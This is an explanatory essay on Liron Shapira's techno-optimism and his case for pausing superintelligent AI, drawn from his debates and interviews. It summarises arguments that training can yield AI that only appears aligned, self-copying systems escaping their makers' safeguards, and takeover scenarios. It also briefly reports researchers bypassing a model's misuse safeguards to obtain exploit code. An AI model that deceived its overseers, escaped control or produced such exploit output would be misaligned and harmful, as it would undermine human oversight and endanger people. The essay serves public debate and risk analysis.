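# Liron Shapira's techno-optimism and the exception he makes for superintelligent AI

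## Who is Liron Shapira, and what does he mean by techno-optimism?

Liron Shapira is a software entrepreneur and angel investor who hosts *Doom Debates*, a YouTube show and podcast about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity. He puts the chance of catastrophe at about 50% and wants companies to stop developing more capable AI. He also calls himself a techno-optimist. He has programmed computers since he was nine, invests in technology companies, and expects AI to keep improving people's lives until it escapes their control.

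In *Liron Debunks The Most Common "AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments*, Shapira (2025) said he had studied computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, worked as a software engineer, and had a start-up in the investment programme Y Combinator. He runs Relationship Hero, a company that sells relationship coaching. The main influence on his views is Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who founded the forum LessWrong and has argued for about two decades that an AI much smarter than people would probably kill them. Shapira began reading Yudkowsky in 2007, at 19 or 20, met him soon afterwards, and says he agrees with 95% of what Yudkowsky writes. In *Why I Started Doom Debates*, Shapira (2026) said that before starting the show he argued on Twitter and led chants at street protests with PauseAI, a volunteer group that campaigns for a halt to training more capable AI systems. He started *Doom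 Debates* in mid-2024. On the show, he asks guests why their P(doom) is lower than his and tries to change their minds.

P(doom) is a person's subjective probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Peter Clarke, Shapira put his own at 50% by 2050 and defined doom as the permanent loss of more than 99% of the value the future could have held. In *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*, a December 2023 interview with the podcaster Theo Jaffee, he had put it at 50% by 2040. He means the number loosely and regards any double-digit percentage as sane. The danger he has in mind comes from superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is better than humans at choosing actions that bring about outcomes, across practically every domain. He thought the AI of mid-2026 was not yet superintelligent.

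Techno-optimism is the view that new technology, on the whole and over time, makes human life much better and that people should encourage it. The word became a slogan in October 2023, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which he argued that technology is the only lasting source of growth and that any slowing of AI will cause deaths. Fortune (2023), covering the reaction that month, compared Andreessen's kind of optimism to blind faith. The magazine also quoted Gary Marcus, the founder of two AI companies, who replied that he was a techno-optimist too, and that long-term optimism did not require anyone to ignore the risks.

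Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a more militant movement related to techno-optimism. It began online in 2022 and holds that people should develop technology, including AI, as fast as possible. One of its leaders is Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum computing engineer who posts as "Beff Jezos". He and his allies argue that the only ethical course is, in the words of Fortune (2023), "propelling technological progress at nearly any cost".

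### The label, by date

Shapira debated Verdon and other accelerationists in a live audio session on X in September 2023. He republished the recording on 30 December 2025, and the notes to *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025) title its closing segment "Why Liron is 'e/acc at Heart'". The inner quotation marks suggest that somebody used the phrase in the debate. But the title comes from the republication, so it is good evidence of how Shapira's show presented him at the end of 2025 and weaker evidence of what he called himself in 2023.

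The sources closest in time to the debate give weaker evidence of Shapira's techno-optimism. In the Jaffee interview of December 2023, he praised an essay on technology by Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, for finding common ground: nobody wants to die, and "We all like techno-optimism." "We all" includes Shapira, but he was summarizing someone else's essay. Three months later he talked to the podcaster Erik Torenberg for Upstream's *Liron Shapira on Why We Need to Pause AI* (2024). The episode notes list his thoughts on e/acc as the first topic after the introductions, but they describe the conversation as "the case against further AI development" and do not call him an optimist.

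By November 2025, Shapira was saying that he loved tech and was deep in it, and that he was also deep into believing the AI doom argument. On 25 March 2026, in a live question-and-answer session titled *Liron's 700% Productivity Increase, Bernie & AOC's Datacenter Ban*, he said plainly, "On one mind, I'm a techno-optimist." He had been praising the AI company Anthropic's strategy like a sports commentator, and had just said that an activist friend would hate to hear it. He said he enjoyed scoring the race between the companies, but also called it a "competition to hell".

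On 16 June 2026 Nathan Labenz, who co-hosts a livestream about AI, remarked that Shapira's background, like that of many people who worry about AI, was that of a "techno-optimist libertarian for the most part". Shapira replied "Totally" in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*. People are most likely to quote this phrase about him, but the wording, including "for the most part", is Labenz's, and it describes Shapira's background. Shapira did agree, but a one-word reply is too little evidence for a political philosophy, particularly as he had come on the programme to welcome a government ban on an Anthropic model.

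Shapira wrote his own version the same month. His subtitle for the Clarke interview includes the phrase "why I'm a techno-optimist in the short term".

Those last four words change the claim a good deal. Andreessen and Marcus are both optimistic about the long run, though Marcus acknowledges dangers along the way. Shapira instead expects good years first, then a 50% chance of ruin. He calls this forecast the Icarus curve. In *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?*, a livestream of 1 May, Shapira (2026) put it in investors' terms: "I'm bearish on the long term, but I'm bullish in the short term."

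His techno-optimism, then, extends only until superintelligent AI arrives when it is a prediction, but has no such limit when it is a view of what technology could do for people. When Shapira explained to Clarke what doom would take away, he pointed to the growth of the last two centuries and said that a naive extrapolation gives a future with a quadrillion times as much value as the present. He thinks doom is terrible partly because the alternative is so good. The qualifier "in the short term" leaves this out and makes him sound gloomier about technology in general than he is.

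### What he is for

Shapira told Clarke that he would rather be alive now than at any other point in history, would have hated to live before the internet, and had come to feel the same about living before AI. When Clarke suggested that technology had robbed people of meaning and purpose, Shapira was unconvinced that ancient tribes had more of either, and thought that a society that ran out of problems could find new ones. He also does not share the more familiar complaints about technology companies. In December 2023 he said that AI risks short of the existential, or nearly so, tended not to concern him, and gave more addictive social media as an example.

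He also told Clarke that if he were in hospital, he would want the very latest AI to assist his doctors. Clarke had brought up a cheap full-body scanner that the image-generation company Midjourney had just announced. Shapira thought the device might turn out to be incremental or niche, but that the general trend of AI in medicine was fantastic.

Shapira depends on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at work. In March 2026 he said it had made him 700% faster, as if there were now seven of him at his company. He hadn't measured this, and qualified the estimate with "if I had to put a number on it". He gave a firmer figure for spending. By May, he said, his company was paying $20,000 a month for AI to help him write code. That was as much as a human engineer's salary, but he preferred the AI because he thought it was worth five engineers.

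In December 2023 Shapira said that he had not endorsed building GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, but that since it existed and seemed harmless, people might as well enjoy it. In June 2026 he took a similar view of its successors, saying he would keep every existing model but would probably stop there, and would be "bummed" about stopping. He acknowledges that "we kind of gambled and won", as the products he praises would not exist if the companies had taken his advice in 2023.

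Shapira is more bullish on growth than most economists. He saw a good chance of the world economy reaching a quadrillion dollars a year before the catastrophe. That would be roughly a ninefold rise from the 2024 figure he looked up on air, $113 trillion, within a period he expects to be short. He also predicted the biggest bull market ever, and high interest rates as companies compete for capital they can use profitably. He thinks some of the gain needs no further AI progress. When Labenz's co-host Prakash Narayanan warned that a halt to AI development would strand a trillion dollars or more of investment and cause a depression, Shapira replied that the models already in use could create trillions of dollars of additional value.

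He has backed the forecast with his own money. In the May livestream he reported buying shares in Google when the market valued the company at under $4 trillion, reasoning that the winner of the new era would be worth $40 trillion. He also considered Anthropic a good buy but held none of it, because investing in a company he was "so against" felt ridiculous. That distinction is hard to maintain. Google also trains frontier AI models, and he gave those models as one of his reasons for buying. His portfolio shows that he believes in the boom, but it isn't a reliable guide to what he approves of.

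The evidence for the libertarian half of Labenz's label is weakest on regulation. Nearly all of Shapira's comments about regulation in these interviews concern AI, and there he wants more of it, though with some libertarian reluctance. When Jaffee asked in 2023 whether putting AI in the hands of one trusted group would concentrate power, Shapira immediately agreed. His ideal was something like the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He conceded that centralising everything "sucks", but argued that the alternative was worse. In June 2026 he welcomed the ban but also called it a clown show.

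Shapira's views on nuclear technology show most clearly how he separates good technologies from bad ones. In the Jaffee interview he accepted that nuclear power is safe, but complained that people use this fact to dismiss the danger of nuclear weapons. He thought that danger was profoundly underrated, and put the risk of nuclear catastrophe at about 1% a year, or 15 to 20% over the rest of the century. Nuclear weapons are therefore also an exception to his optimism, though he believes superintelligent AI is a much larger one.

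### Useless technology and dangerous technology

Shapira has also turned against blockchain, a technology he came to see as merely pointless. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no central authority, and Bitcoin was its first major application. Shapira was an early enthusiast. He told Jaffee that he was recommending Bitcoin on Twitter in 2011, made about $100,000 from it and lost most of that by trading. An early stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase earned him $6 million over ten years, which he attributed to luck. By the time Coinbase went public, he had lost faith in the industry and sold most of his holding.

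Shapira's argument starts from the fact that digital signatures already prove who wrote a record, and an ordinary database can be open for anyone to audit. A blockchain adds protection against double spending, which means that nobody can pay two people with the same token, even without a bank checking. That protection is expensive, and it matters only if the ledger is the final authority on who owns what. This is true of a cryptocurrency, because the token is just an entry in the ledger, but not of anything in the physical world. Suppose, Shapira said, that a token on a blockchain gave him the right to live in his house, and a thief stole the token. He would call the police and go on living there. His ownership depended on an outside authority all along, so the blockchain's protection added nothing. He concluded that blockchains have no use beyond cryptocurrency, and he thought even that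 use had a million problems.

Jaffee objected that Bitcoin's price had more than doubled that year. Shapira attributed the rise to loose money following the stock market. The rise also doesn't refute his claim, which was about uses. His boast that the industry had since collapsed by 99% was less well supported. When Jaffee asked where the number came from, Shapira described his prediction again.

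Shapira's objection to superintelligent AI differs from his objection to blockchains. He thought blockchain investors would lose their money, but anyone could avoid that by not investing, and he proposed no ban. He thinks superintelligent AI would permanently harm everyone, including people who never bought or used it. He expects that harm because he thinks the technology will work, which is why he asks governments to stop it. In May, he told his livestream audience that crypto had been roughly zero-sum, with traders trying to beat one another, whereas the value in AI was real.

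The two claims also differ in what evidence would refute them. One popular blockchain product that had no currency and really needed the ledger would refute the first, but a popular AI product would not refute the second, since Shapira predicts many of them before the disaster. His record on crypto therefore gives only limited support to his claim about AI. In 2023 he suggested that superforecasters, people with proven records of prediction, would have missed the crypto collapse just as they might be missing the danger from AI. The comparison is fair as a warning that good forecasters can overlook how a technology works. But spotting that a product has no function is much easier than foreseeing what a machine more capable than its makers would do.

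## Why does he make an exception for superintelligent AI?

Shapira thinks that people make new technology good by trial and error, and that superintelligent AI will end the trials. He put this most compactly in March 2026, at an online symposium that the journalist Claire Berlinski holds for her readers. Shapira, in *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, said that developers normally tinker with a technology until it works well, but that this one would be "the last thing that we're ever able to tinker on". Together with what he has said elsewhere about how companies train AI, the argument has four steps:

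1. Most technologies remain tools, and people can correct the harm they do. (This is a generalisation from history.)
2. At some point AI will steer outcomes better than humans do. (Shapira reasons that such a system is possible. That companies will build one, and soon, is a forecast.)
3. Current training works because humans can judge what the AI produces. It will fail once the AI's plans exceed their judgment. (This is reasoning, plus a forecast that nobody finds a better method in time.)
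4. Humans then lose control for good, so they get no second attempt. (This is a forecast.)

### Steering outcomes

Shapira uses "steering outcomes" to mean starting from a result and working back to the actions that will produce it. A chess program does this better than any human, but only on a chessboard. Humans do it across the physical world, which he thinks is why people keep tigers in zoos. Someone at the symposium objected that a lone human in a tiger's cage would do badly, and that people owe their power to thousands of years of cooperation. That is true, but copies of an AI can cooperate too. Shapira added that even if intelligence couldn't go far beyond the human level, AIs would still be faster than people and outnumber them.

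Shapira thinks machines can do much better than the brain for several reasons. The brain runs on 20 watts, and engineers could give a machine 20 megawatts. In 2023 he told Theo Jaffee that the width of the birth canal had probably limited the size of human heads. He also thought that someone in 1800 could have understood relativity if a teacher had explained it, so people are slow to discover even ideas they can understand.

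These are good reasons to think a better steerer is possible, but poor evidence of when one will arrive. At LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley in June 2026, an audience member argued that training such a system might take more electricity than the Earth can supply. Shapira replied that the brain needs only 20 watts. That proves efficient intelligence is physically possible, but not that engineers will match it by 2036, which was roughly what he meant by "soon".

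Later that month Shapira told Peter Clarke that nobody could yet tell an AI to make a billion dollars and leave it to manage everything, including the people. He expects another breakthrough on the scale of GPT-4 or Claude Code to change this, though he admits he couldn't have predicted when the earlier ones would come.

### The teacher and the student

Companies shape their models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the AI's answers and training makes the kinds of answer they like more likely. Shapira told Jaffee that this worked well for GPT-4 because an expert could always tell when it was wrong. But if an AI shows people a plan better than any they could devise, they can only say that it looks good, and training will reward plans for looking good. He compares the AI to a bright student who can pass a stupid teacher's test without learning the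 subject.

Jaffee suggested that checking a plan might be easier than making one. Shapira agreed that this holds for some problems, such as protein folding, but not for acting in the real world, where even defining what one wants is hard. Someone who receives a hundred lines of complicated code may not know whether to run it. He was also sceptical of having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, saying that clever people had failed to convince one another about blockchain.

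When Jaffee asked for empirical evidence that today's methods would break down, Shapira said this limited the kind of evidence he could offer, and argued from logic instead. His logic is sound, since people can't reliably reward what they can't recognise. But it shows only that nobody will have verified the AI's goals, which could still be good.

Ishan, a debater at LessOnline, raised a similar objection. He said an untrained network has no wish to kill anybody, and asked why we should suppose that training merely hides one. Shapira answered that programs able to copy themselves and seize resources would eventually spread, as life once spread on Earth, even if most AIs were nice. He later pointed to computer viruses that did more damage than their authors intended. This reply differs from the argument about the student, and it is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require AI to be hostile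 by default. It requires only one system to escape, but it assumes that all the well-behaved systems will fail to stop it.

The evidence so far slightly favours the optimists. In early 2026 Liron Shapira wrote that Claude Code had surprised him by becoming so capable while remaining friendly and willing to accept correction, and he asked the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes how this should change his P(doom). Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, gave Shapira less flattering examples: ChatGPT's extreme sycophancy, and the chatbot Grok praising Hitler and undressing people in photographs. Casper said that companies had eventually patched all of these faults with simple methods that researchers understood by the end of 2023. Trial and error therefore still works on AI, even though companies apply it carelessly. This is consistent with Shapira's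 third step, because people can still recognise the faults.

### No second attempt

Shapira expects the loss of control to be permanent because a more capable AI would keep responding to whatever people did. It could copy itself and build successors, which might not inherit the safeguards its makers had put into the first version. He told Clarke that by the time people saw that the AI had only learned to pass their tests, they would have no power to give it another one.

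Shapira also describes a second route to disaster, in which AI obeys its owners. Each owner commands something like a genie, and one of the owners is a terrorist. At LessOnline he claimed that even obedient superintelligences would lead to a lethal outcome. About two weeks later he told Clarke that he had been "somewhat convinced" by a happier scenario, in which the first few genies agree on a way to govern the world peacefully. He now attributes most of his probability of disaster to superintelligences that don't care what humanity wants. His case therefore depends mainly on the claim that training will fail, the step for which he has the least direct evidence.

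### The Icarus curve

Shapira named his forecast the Icarus curve, after the Greek myth in which Icarus flies higher and higher towards the sun until his wings melt and he falls into the sea. In the forecast, the fall comes when AI begins to steer outcomes better than people do. He also compared the situation to that of a turkey whose life gets better every day until it is slaughtered.

People often ask Shapira how the last two centuries of growth could lead to doom. He answers that the trend itself couldn't, but that "you can't extrapolate" from it. During all of that growth humans chose the goals, so better technology mostly meant that people got more of what they wanted. He predicts that this link will break, and that technology could then keep improving without doing people any good. In June 2026 he gave Nathan Labenz and Prakash Narayanan the example of an AI that turns the Earth into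 a factory for space probes and runs it hot enough to boil the oceans. Output would soar, but nobody would be alive to benefit.

Good years before the break are not evidence for or against Shapira's view, because he and optimists about superintelligent AI both expect them. In 2023 he told Jaffee that slow progress would make him less worried, and that he would change his mind a great deal if an AI became a better general problem solver than a human and did not then foom. Foom is a very fast rise in an AI's abilities once it can improve itself or build its successors. But if Shapira is right, nobody will be able to act on the result of the second test.

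### His numbers

In December 2023, Shapira gave a 50% chance of doom by 2040. By June 2026, he had moved the date to 2050. In 2023 he said the figure could also be called 10 to 90%, and thought it might reach 60 or 70% by 2060. In 2026 he also told Clarke that there was about a 10% chance of a foom within the next year, "maybe two years", and a 40% chance that by the early 2030s an unstoppable AI would have killed everyone or deprived humanity of nearly all its future. On those figures, most of the danger comes early. If the world reached the mid-2030s safely, the remaining chance of doom by 2050 would be about one in six.

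That is probably more precise than the numbers justify. He told Clarke that he uses 50% partly to show how overconfident he finds people who say 0.01%.

The definition of doom matters more. Besides the loss of more than 99% of future value, Shapira offered Clarke a definition he thought might be cleaner, a future with less value than the present. These are very different, because 1% of the quadrillion-fold future he had in mind is still ten trillion times the present. A civilisation that stayed a little richer than today's forever would count as doom under the first definition but not the second. He put the probability of doom at 50% under both, which suggests that he expects doom to be something close to extinction and gives little weight to the outcomes in between.

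### Is AI his only exception?

He also makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he estimates carry a 1% annual risk of catastrophe. Jaffee pointed out that the world had lived with these weapons for eighty years, and wondered whether Shapira overestimated the danger. Shapira replied that at a 1% annual risk, the chance of getting through eighty years is 0.99 to the 80th power, or about 45% (he said 44%). A world with that much risk would survive eighty years nearly half the time, so our survival is only weak evidence that the risk is lower.

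The same arithmetic doesn't fit his estimate of 15 to 20% for the rest of the century. At 1% a year, the risk from 2023 to 2100 would be about 54%. He explained that the risks in different years might be correlated, which can reconcile the two estimates. For example, if there is a one-in-five chance that the true risk is 5% a year and a four-in-five chance that it is zero, the average risk for the coming year is 1%, but the total through 2100 is only about 20%.

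He told Jaffee that AI doom was 10 to 100 times more likely than nuclear doom, which is harder to reconcile with his other estimates. A 50% risk of AI doom by 2040 is about 4% a year, only four times his nuclear figure of 1%. The larger ratio makes sense if he was counting only nuclear wars from which humanity never recovers. He didn't say he was, but in 2026 he described the 1% as the chance of going back to the Stone Age, and humanity could recover from that.

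The weapons also differ from AI in how they do harm. A nuclear missile stays where people put it and has no plans of its own. Biological risk, which Shapira ranks alongside nuclear risk just below AI, is more like AI risk. An engineered virus copies itself and nobody can recall it, so it too is an exception to the rule that people can correct their mistakes. But a virus can't think of a way around a vaccine, whereas he expects a superintelligent AI to think of ways around people's defenses.

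Still, Shapira wants to stop superintelligent AI because of the size of the risk, not the difference in kind. When Casper put his own P(doom) at 5 to 10%, Shapira agreed that this was alarming, but said that at such a figure he would "start to become an accelerationist", because nuclear doom was at least as likely over the next century and a good AI might help prevent it. He would change his position even though AI would be just as hard to correct at a P(doom) of 5% as at 50%. The four steps are his reasons for thinking the risk is large.

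### When a delay is worth the cost: an illustration

The numbers here are invented, apart from the nuclear risk. Suppose that superintelligent AI leads either to a good future lasting a thousand years or to a permanent loss worth nothing, and that the chance of loss is *p*. A pause uses up a share *c* of the good future's value, because the growth arrives late, and cuts the chance of loss by *d*. The expected value is 1 − *p* without the pause and (1 − *p* + *d*)(1 − *c*) with it. The pause is worth having when

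*d* > *c*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *c*).

A ten-year pause means losing ten years out of a thousand, or 1%. The loss is larger if a good AI would have ended the nuclear danger, because each year of waiting then carries a 1% risk of nuclear catastrophe, which counts in the table as another permanent loss.

| Pause | Value lost (*c*) | Cut needed if AI risk is 50% | Cut needed if AI risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
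| Ten years, ignoring nuclear risk | 1% | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |
| Ten years, with nuclear risk | 10.5% | 5.8 points | Impossible (over 10 points) |
| Fifty years, with nuclear risk | 42.5% | 37 points | Impossible |

With the nuclear risk included, the calculation for a ten-year pause roughly matches the answer Shapira gave Casper. If the risk from AI is 50%, a modest improvement in safety justifies the wait, but at 10% even a pause that removed all the danger from AI would do slightly more harm than good. The calculation understates the case for the pause, though, because people might recover from a nuclear war.

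The length of the pause also matters a great deal. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a pause is unlikely to last extremely long, because people would hardly forget about something so valuable. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, so a pause would probably bring a long collapse in funding, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Both could be right about the timing. A fifty-year slump would be short compared with a thousand years of benefits, but those fifty years would be dangerous if Shapira's nuclear figure is right.

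### What he would stop

Shapira wants "no more frontier capabilities upgrades for a while", but would let people keep using the models they already have. When Labenz asked whether banning only self-improving AI would be enough, Shapira kept to the broader category of frontier capabilities, though he called his answer vague. He also finds it hard to say when the halt should begin.

Shapira would let theoretical work continue during a pause. He wants researchers to find out what goals a superintelligence would have and what stable state it would settle into, questions that Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute used to study. Casper, who also supports a pause, would extend it to research on aligning superintelligent systems with their makers' goals, and Shapira objected to that.

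To enforce the pause, he suggested to Berlinski's group that every advanced chip should need regular authorisation to keep running. The United States and China would each hold a key, and the chips would stop if both turned their keys. He said policy was outside his expertise and called this only the least insane proposal he had seen. He thought it might work for just a few years, until dangerous AI could run on a laptop. Even with a pause, he expected several years of above-average growth, because most software engineers had yet to adopt the tools already on sale.

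The pause would end when the theory was good enough, and Shapira has set no date for that. In March he said he would love to have "many decades to figure everything out". Going by the illustration above, a pause that long would be justified only if it removed most of the risk from AI.

If existing models stay in use, AI could also become more capable without anyone training a new one. Shapira told Labenz that a company of AI agents, with one managing the project and another checking the work, might overcome the errors that still limit AI on long tasks. Users could build such a company from models they already have.

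## How does he use the position against accelerationists and libertarians?

Shapira agrees with accelerationists about almost every technology, but not about superintelligent AI. He argued about that exception with Guillaume Verdon, Bayeslord (a pseudonymous accelerationist) and others in the nearly four-hour session on X in September 2023. When he republished the recording, Shapira summed up his opponents' view as being that AI is unlikely to doom humanity, because that would be an "illegal exception" to the rule that speeding up new technology always has the highest expected value.

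### What accelerationists say

Accelerationists describe their case differently. In a March 2023 audio session, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon explained how e/acc began. He said that mathematicians and physicists can fall into a "doomer rabbit hole" and become nihilists, since the universe may end in heat death anyway. He got out by understanding the forces that had produced life and intelligence, and where they were heading. The investor Joe Lonsdale, who interviewed him, described e/acc as a counterforce to movements that spread distrust of technology, including degrowth, which opposes economic growth. Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, reported that Verdon thinks AI doomers are taking humanity in the worst possible direction.

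None of this explains why AI would turn out well. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong post, thought the real disagreement was over whether to believe in the "inherently aligning behavior of markets". The commenter also reported that Verdon doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness in it would have less value. Bad outcomes happen all the time, so that argument works only if something, such as the market, steers AI towards valuable outcomes.

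Shapira's agreement with accelerationists about most technology helps him in debate. Verdon founded e/acc to oppose people who distrust technology, and Shapira is not one of them. If an accelerationist lists what electricity and vaccines have done for humanity, Shapira can agree with the whole list, and they then have to argue about AI itself. The chapter titles of the 2023 recording suggest that they mostly argued about AI, including foom, the limits that chaos puts on prediction, whether hardware or algorithms hold progress back, and how hard it would be to switch an AI off. The segment on why Shapira is "e/acc at heart" comes in the last half-hour.

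Those titles also suggest that "illegal exception" is unfair to his opponents. Someone who thinks hardware will hold an AI back has a specific reason to expect no catastrophe and doesn't need a rule about technology in general. Shapira's approach also makes his own case harder, because once he grants that new technology is usually good, he has to show that AI is different.

### Would AI successors be a loss?

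The pseudonymous accelerationist Lumpenspace organised the Delight Nexus conference in Berkeley. He doesn't quite belong to Verdon's camp, as he cares about intelligence and evolution but not much about thermodynamics. Shapira asked him for his P(doom) in *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)* in spring 2026. Lumpenspace thought there was almost no chance of a universe without value, but about a 30% chance of one without biological humans, probably within two generations. This didn't trouble him. He said AI would supersede humans rather than eliminate them, and that he valued few of the things people share with monkeys.

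Shapira calls himself a transhumanist, meaning he is open to people changing into something beyond today's humans, and he would accept digital descendants as worthy successors. But he complained that people who say they would accept such successors tend to end up endorsing whatever conquers everything in the next ten or twenty years, even if it has no more value than a cancer.

Shapira and Lumpenspace agreed that a universe full of tiny paperclips, Yudkowsky's example of a worthless goal, would be a waste, but they disagreed about whether a superintelligent AI could have that goal. Shapira accepts the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Lumpenspace rejects it. He pointed out that from ants to mice to cats to people, goals become more varied and animals take more interest in improving their own abilities. He said an AI clever enough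 to overcome humanity would find paperclips boring.

Shapira asked where the boredom would come from if nobody had programmed it. He imagined a "goal engine", a program that works out how to achieve whatever its owner asks for. He also mentioned Jiro Ono, the subject of the documentary *Jiro Dreams of Sushi*, who seems highly intelligent and wants only to make perfect sushi. Lumpenspace replied that nobody could imagine the mathematician John von Neumann aspiring to be the world's best sudoku player. Shapira conceded that there was some correlation between intelligence and goals among humans, but thought Lumpenspace was relying on it for a lot of safety.

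Lumpenspace had a better argument, based on competition. He said an AI that wanted intelligence for its own sake would beat one that wanted only to copy itself. Shapira answered that the self-copying AI would also seek intelligence to defeat its rivals, and would stop once it had enough. This is a good reply, because an AI can work just as hard for something it wants only as a means.

Lumpenspace then argued that improving oneself changes one's goals. He noted that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet they use condoms. The example counts against the idea that an AI would make paperclips forever, but it also counts against the optimists' case. If an AI's goals change as it improves itself, a company that has trained it to be kind can't rely on it staying kind, which is what Shapira fears.

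They also argued about what a superintelligent AI could physically do. Shapira thought it could kill everyone with undetected nanobots, machines built from individual molecules. Lumpenspace objected that billions of nanobots would need energy and a way to communicate, and that the radio spectrum is limited. Shapira gave up the idea that everyone might die in the same second and suggested the same week instead. He added that an AI could take over with 2026 technology, just by understanding human psychology and using the internet well. Lumpenspace said the physical limits he had raised wouldn't save humanity, so this dispute had little bearing on the risk.

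They would still have disagreed about values. Lumpenspace said that an *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, would have found a modern city terrifying, and he was glad that such creatures had been unable to align us with their goals. Shapira guessed that at least 20% of all humans who have ever lived would approve of modern life overall if they heard a full description, even if they disliked parts of it, such as its acceptance of homosexuality. He thought morality could bend that far, but that Lumpenspace was letting it "bend too much and snap". Lumpenspace answered that superintelligence would be much further from us than we are from people of 5,000 years ago. Shapira thinks the important thing is that humans, unlike rats, can ask what the world should be like in a hundred years.

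Shapira and Lumpenspace are both enthusiastic about technology and would welcome a future very different from the present, but Lumpenspace would call some outcomes progress that Shapira would call doom.

### Would AI trade with us?

In the livestream of 16 June 2026, Prakash Narayanan argued that an AI that didn't care about people might still find them worth trading with. He asked why humans needed to stay in control at all, since by his estimate about half of them are small farmers or shopkeepers. He asked how much control a farmer in Uganda has now.

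Shapira replied that distance protects the farmer, because Americans have no button that would harvest the atoms in Uganda and put $1,000 in their bank accounts. Narayanan said they did have one, the Buy button on Amazon, which sets off a chain of firms that ends with cotton from Uganda. He thought it would make no difference if the buyer were an AI.

Shapira recognised this as Ricardo's law, or comparative advantage. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Shapira said a market needs many preconditions, which people overlook because they are used to trading with other people. People don't trade with cows, for example, but decide where the cows will live.

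An example with invented numbers shows what he means. Suppose that in a day an AI can produce 100 kilos of cotton or 200 kilos of maize on a plot of land, and that the farmer can produce one kilo of either on a similar plot. To grow a kilo of cotton, the AI gives up two kilos of maize, while the farmer gives up only one. If the farmer grows cotton and sells it for 1.5 kilos of maize, he gets half a kilo more maize than he could have grown, and the AI saves half a kilo. Ricardo was right that both gain. But if the AI took the farmer's plot, it would gain 200 kilos of maize a day, which is 400 times what it gains from trading with him. The farmer keeps his land only if the AI would lose too much by taking it or if the AI respects his rights.

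Trade doesn't guarantee him a living, either. If he needs two kilos of maize a day and trade gets him 1.5, he will starve, even though he would be worse off without it.

Shapira gave two reasons why the United States doesn't seize Uganda: the land isn't worth much to Americans, and they believe in other countries' sovereignty. That belief is fairly recent. Britain ruled Uganda as a protectorate until 1962, so even between groups of humans, trade hasn't always protected the weaker side. Narayanan was right that the farmer has little influence over the world economy, but the farmer's safety depends on how the people with power treat him, so he too has something to lose if an AI replaces them.

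Richard Hanania, a pro-market commentator who runs the Center for the Study of Partisanship and Ideology, debated Shapira in 2025. In *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira*, Shapira listed Hanania's objections, which included that intelligence has diminishing returns, that alignment will be fairly trivial, and that AI will seek power only if someone programs it to. Two others resemble Narayanan's: superintelligent AI will negotiate with humans, and several such AIs will keep one another in check. Negotiation has the same weakness as trade, since people would need something that the AI couldn't just take. Rival AIs might well stop any one of them from taking everything, but they could also make a deal that left people out. In an essay that Shapira linked to, Hanania admitted that he had always found the doomers' arguments somewhat compelling, and that his instinct against them might be motivated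 reasoning.

### Would a pause cause a depression?

Narayanan also thought the AI boom had made it very hard to persuade politicians to support a pause. He expected companies to spend between $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion on AI over two years, and said they would need strong growth from 2027 to 2029 to earn it back. He said a pause would cut the share prices of the ten largest companies by 90% because of a "vague and unspecified claim of disaster".

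Shapira agreed that a pause would be painful, especially for medicine. "There's no decelerationists in the hospital ward," he said. But he didn't expect a depression. He said the money had already been spent, and he was relying on the trillions that existing models could still create.

He was too quick to dismiss the problem. Much of the spending that Narayanan described was still to come. If companies cancelled it, chipmakers and builders would lose those orders at once, however useful the existing chips were. Investors would also need $300 billion a year just to recover $1.5 trillion, if the equipment lasts five years. Today's models might create that much value and more, but once nobody could release a better one, rivals would probably catch up and cut their prices. Users would then get most of the benefit. A large fall in share prices therefore seems likely. A depression would be much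 worse, and Narayanan's only evidence for one was the size of the investment.

### The government's action against Claude Fable

A pause also needs someone to enforce it, which is a problem for Shapira, who agreed that he was mostly a libertarian. He faced that problem in June 2026, when the US government acted against two of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners working on cyberdefence. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable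 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the Commerce Department issued the order using its power over exports.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, getting the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at over 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the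 reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often than before. Anthropic also promised to let the government test future frontier models before release.

Shapira reacted on 16 June, while the models were still off. He called the action a clown show, said the government had bad motives and no plan for China, and suggested that it was probably time for a new administration. But he was happy about the action because the precedent mattered more to him than the government's reasons. He said it had smashed the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider thinkable, and that technology companies could no longer believe they were untouchable.

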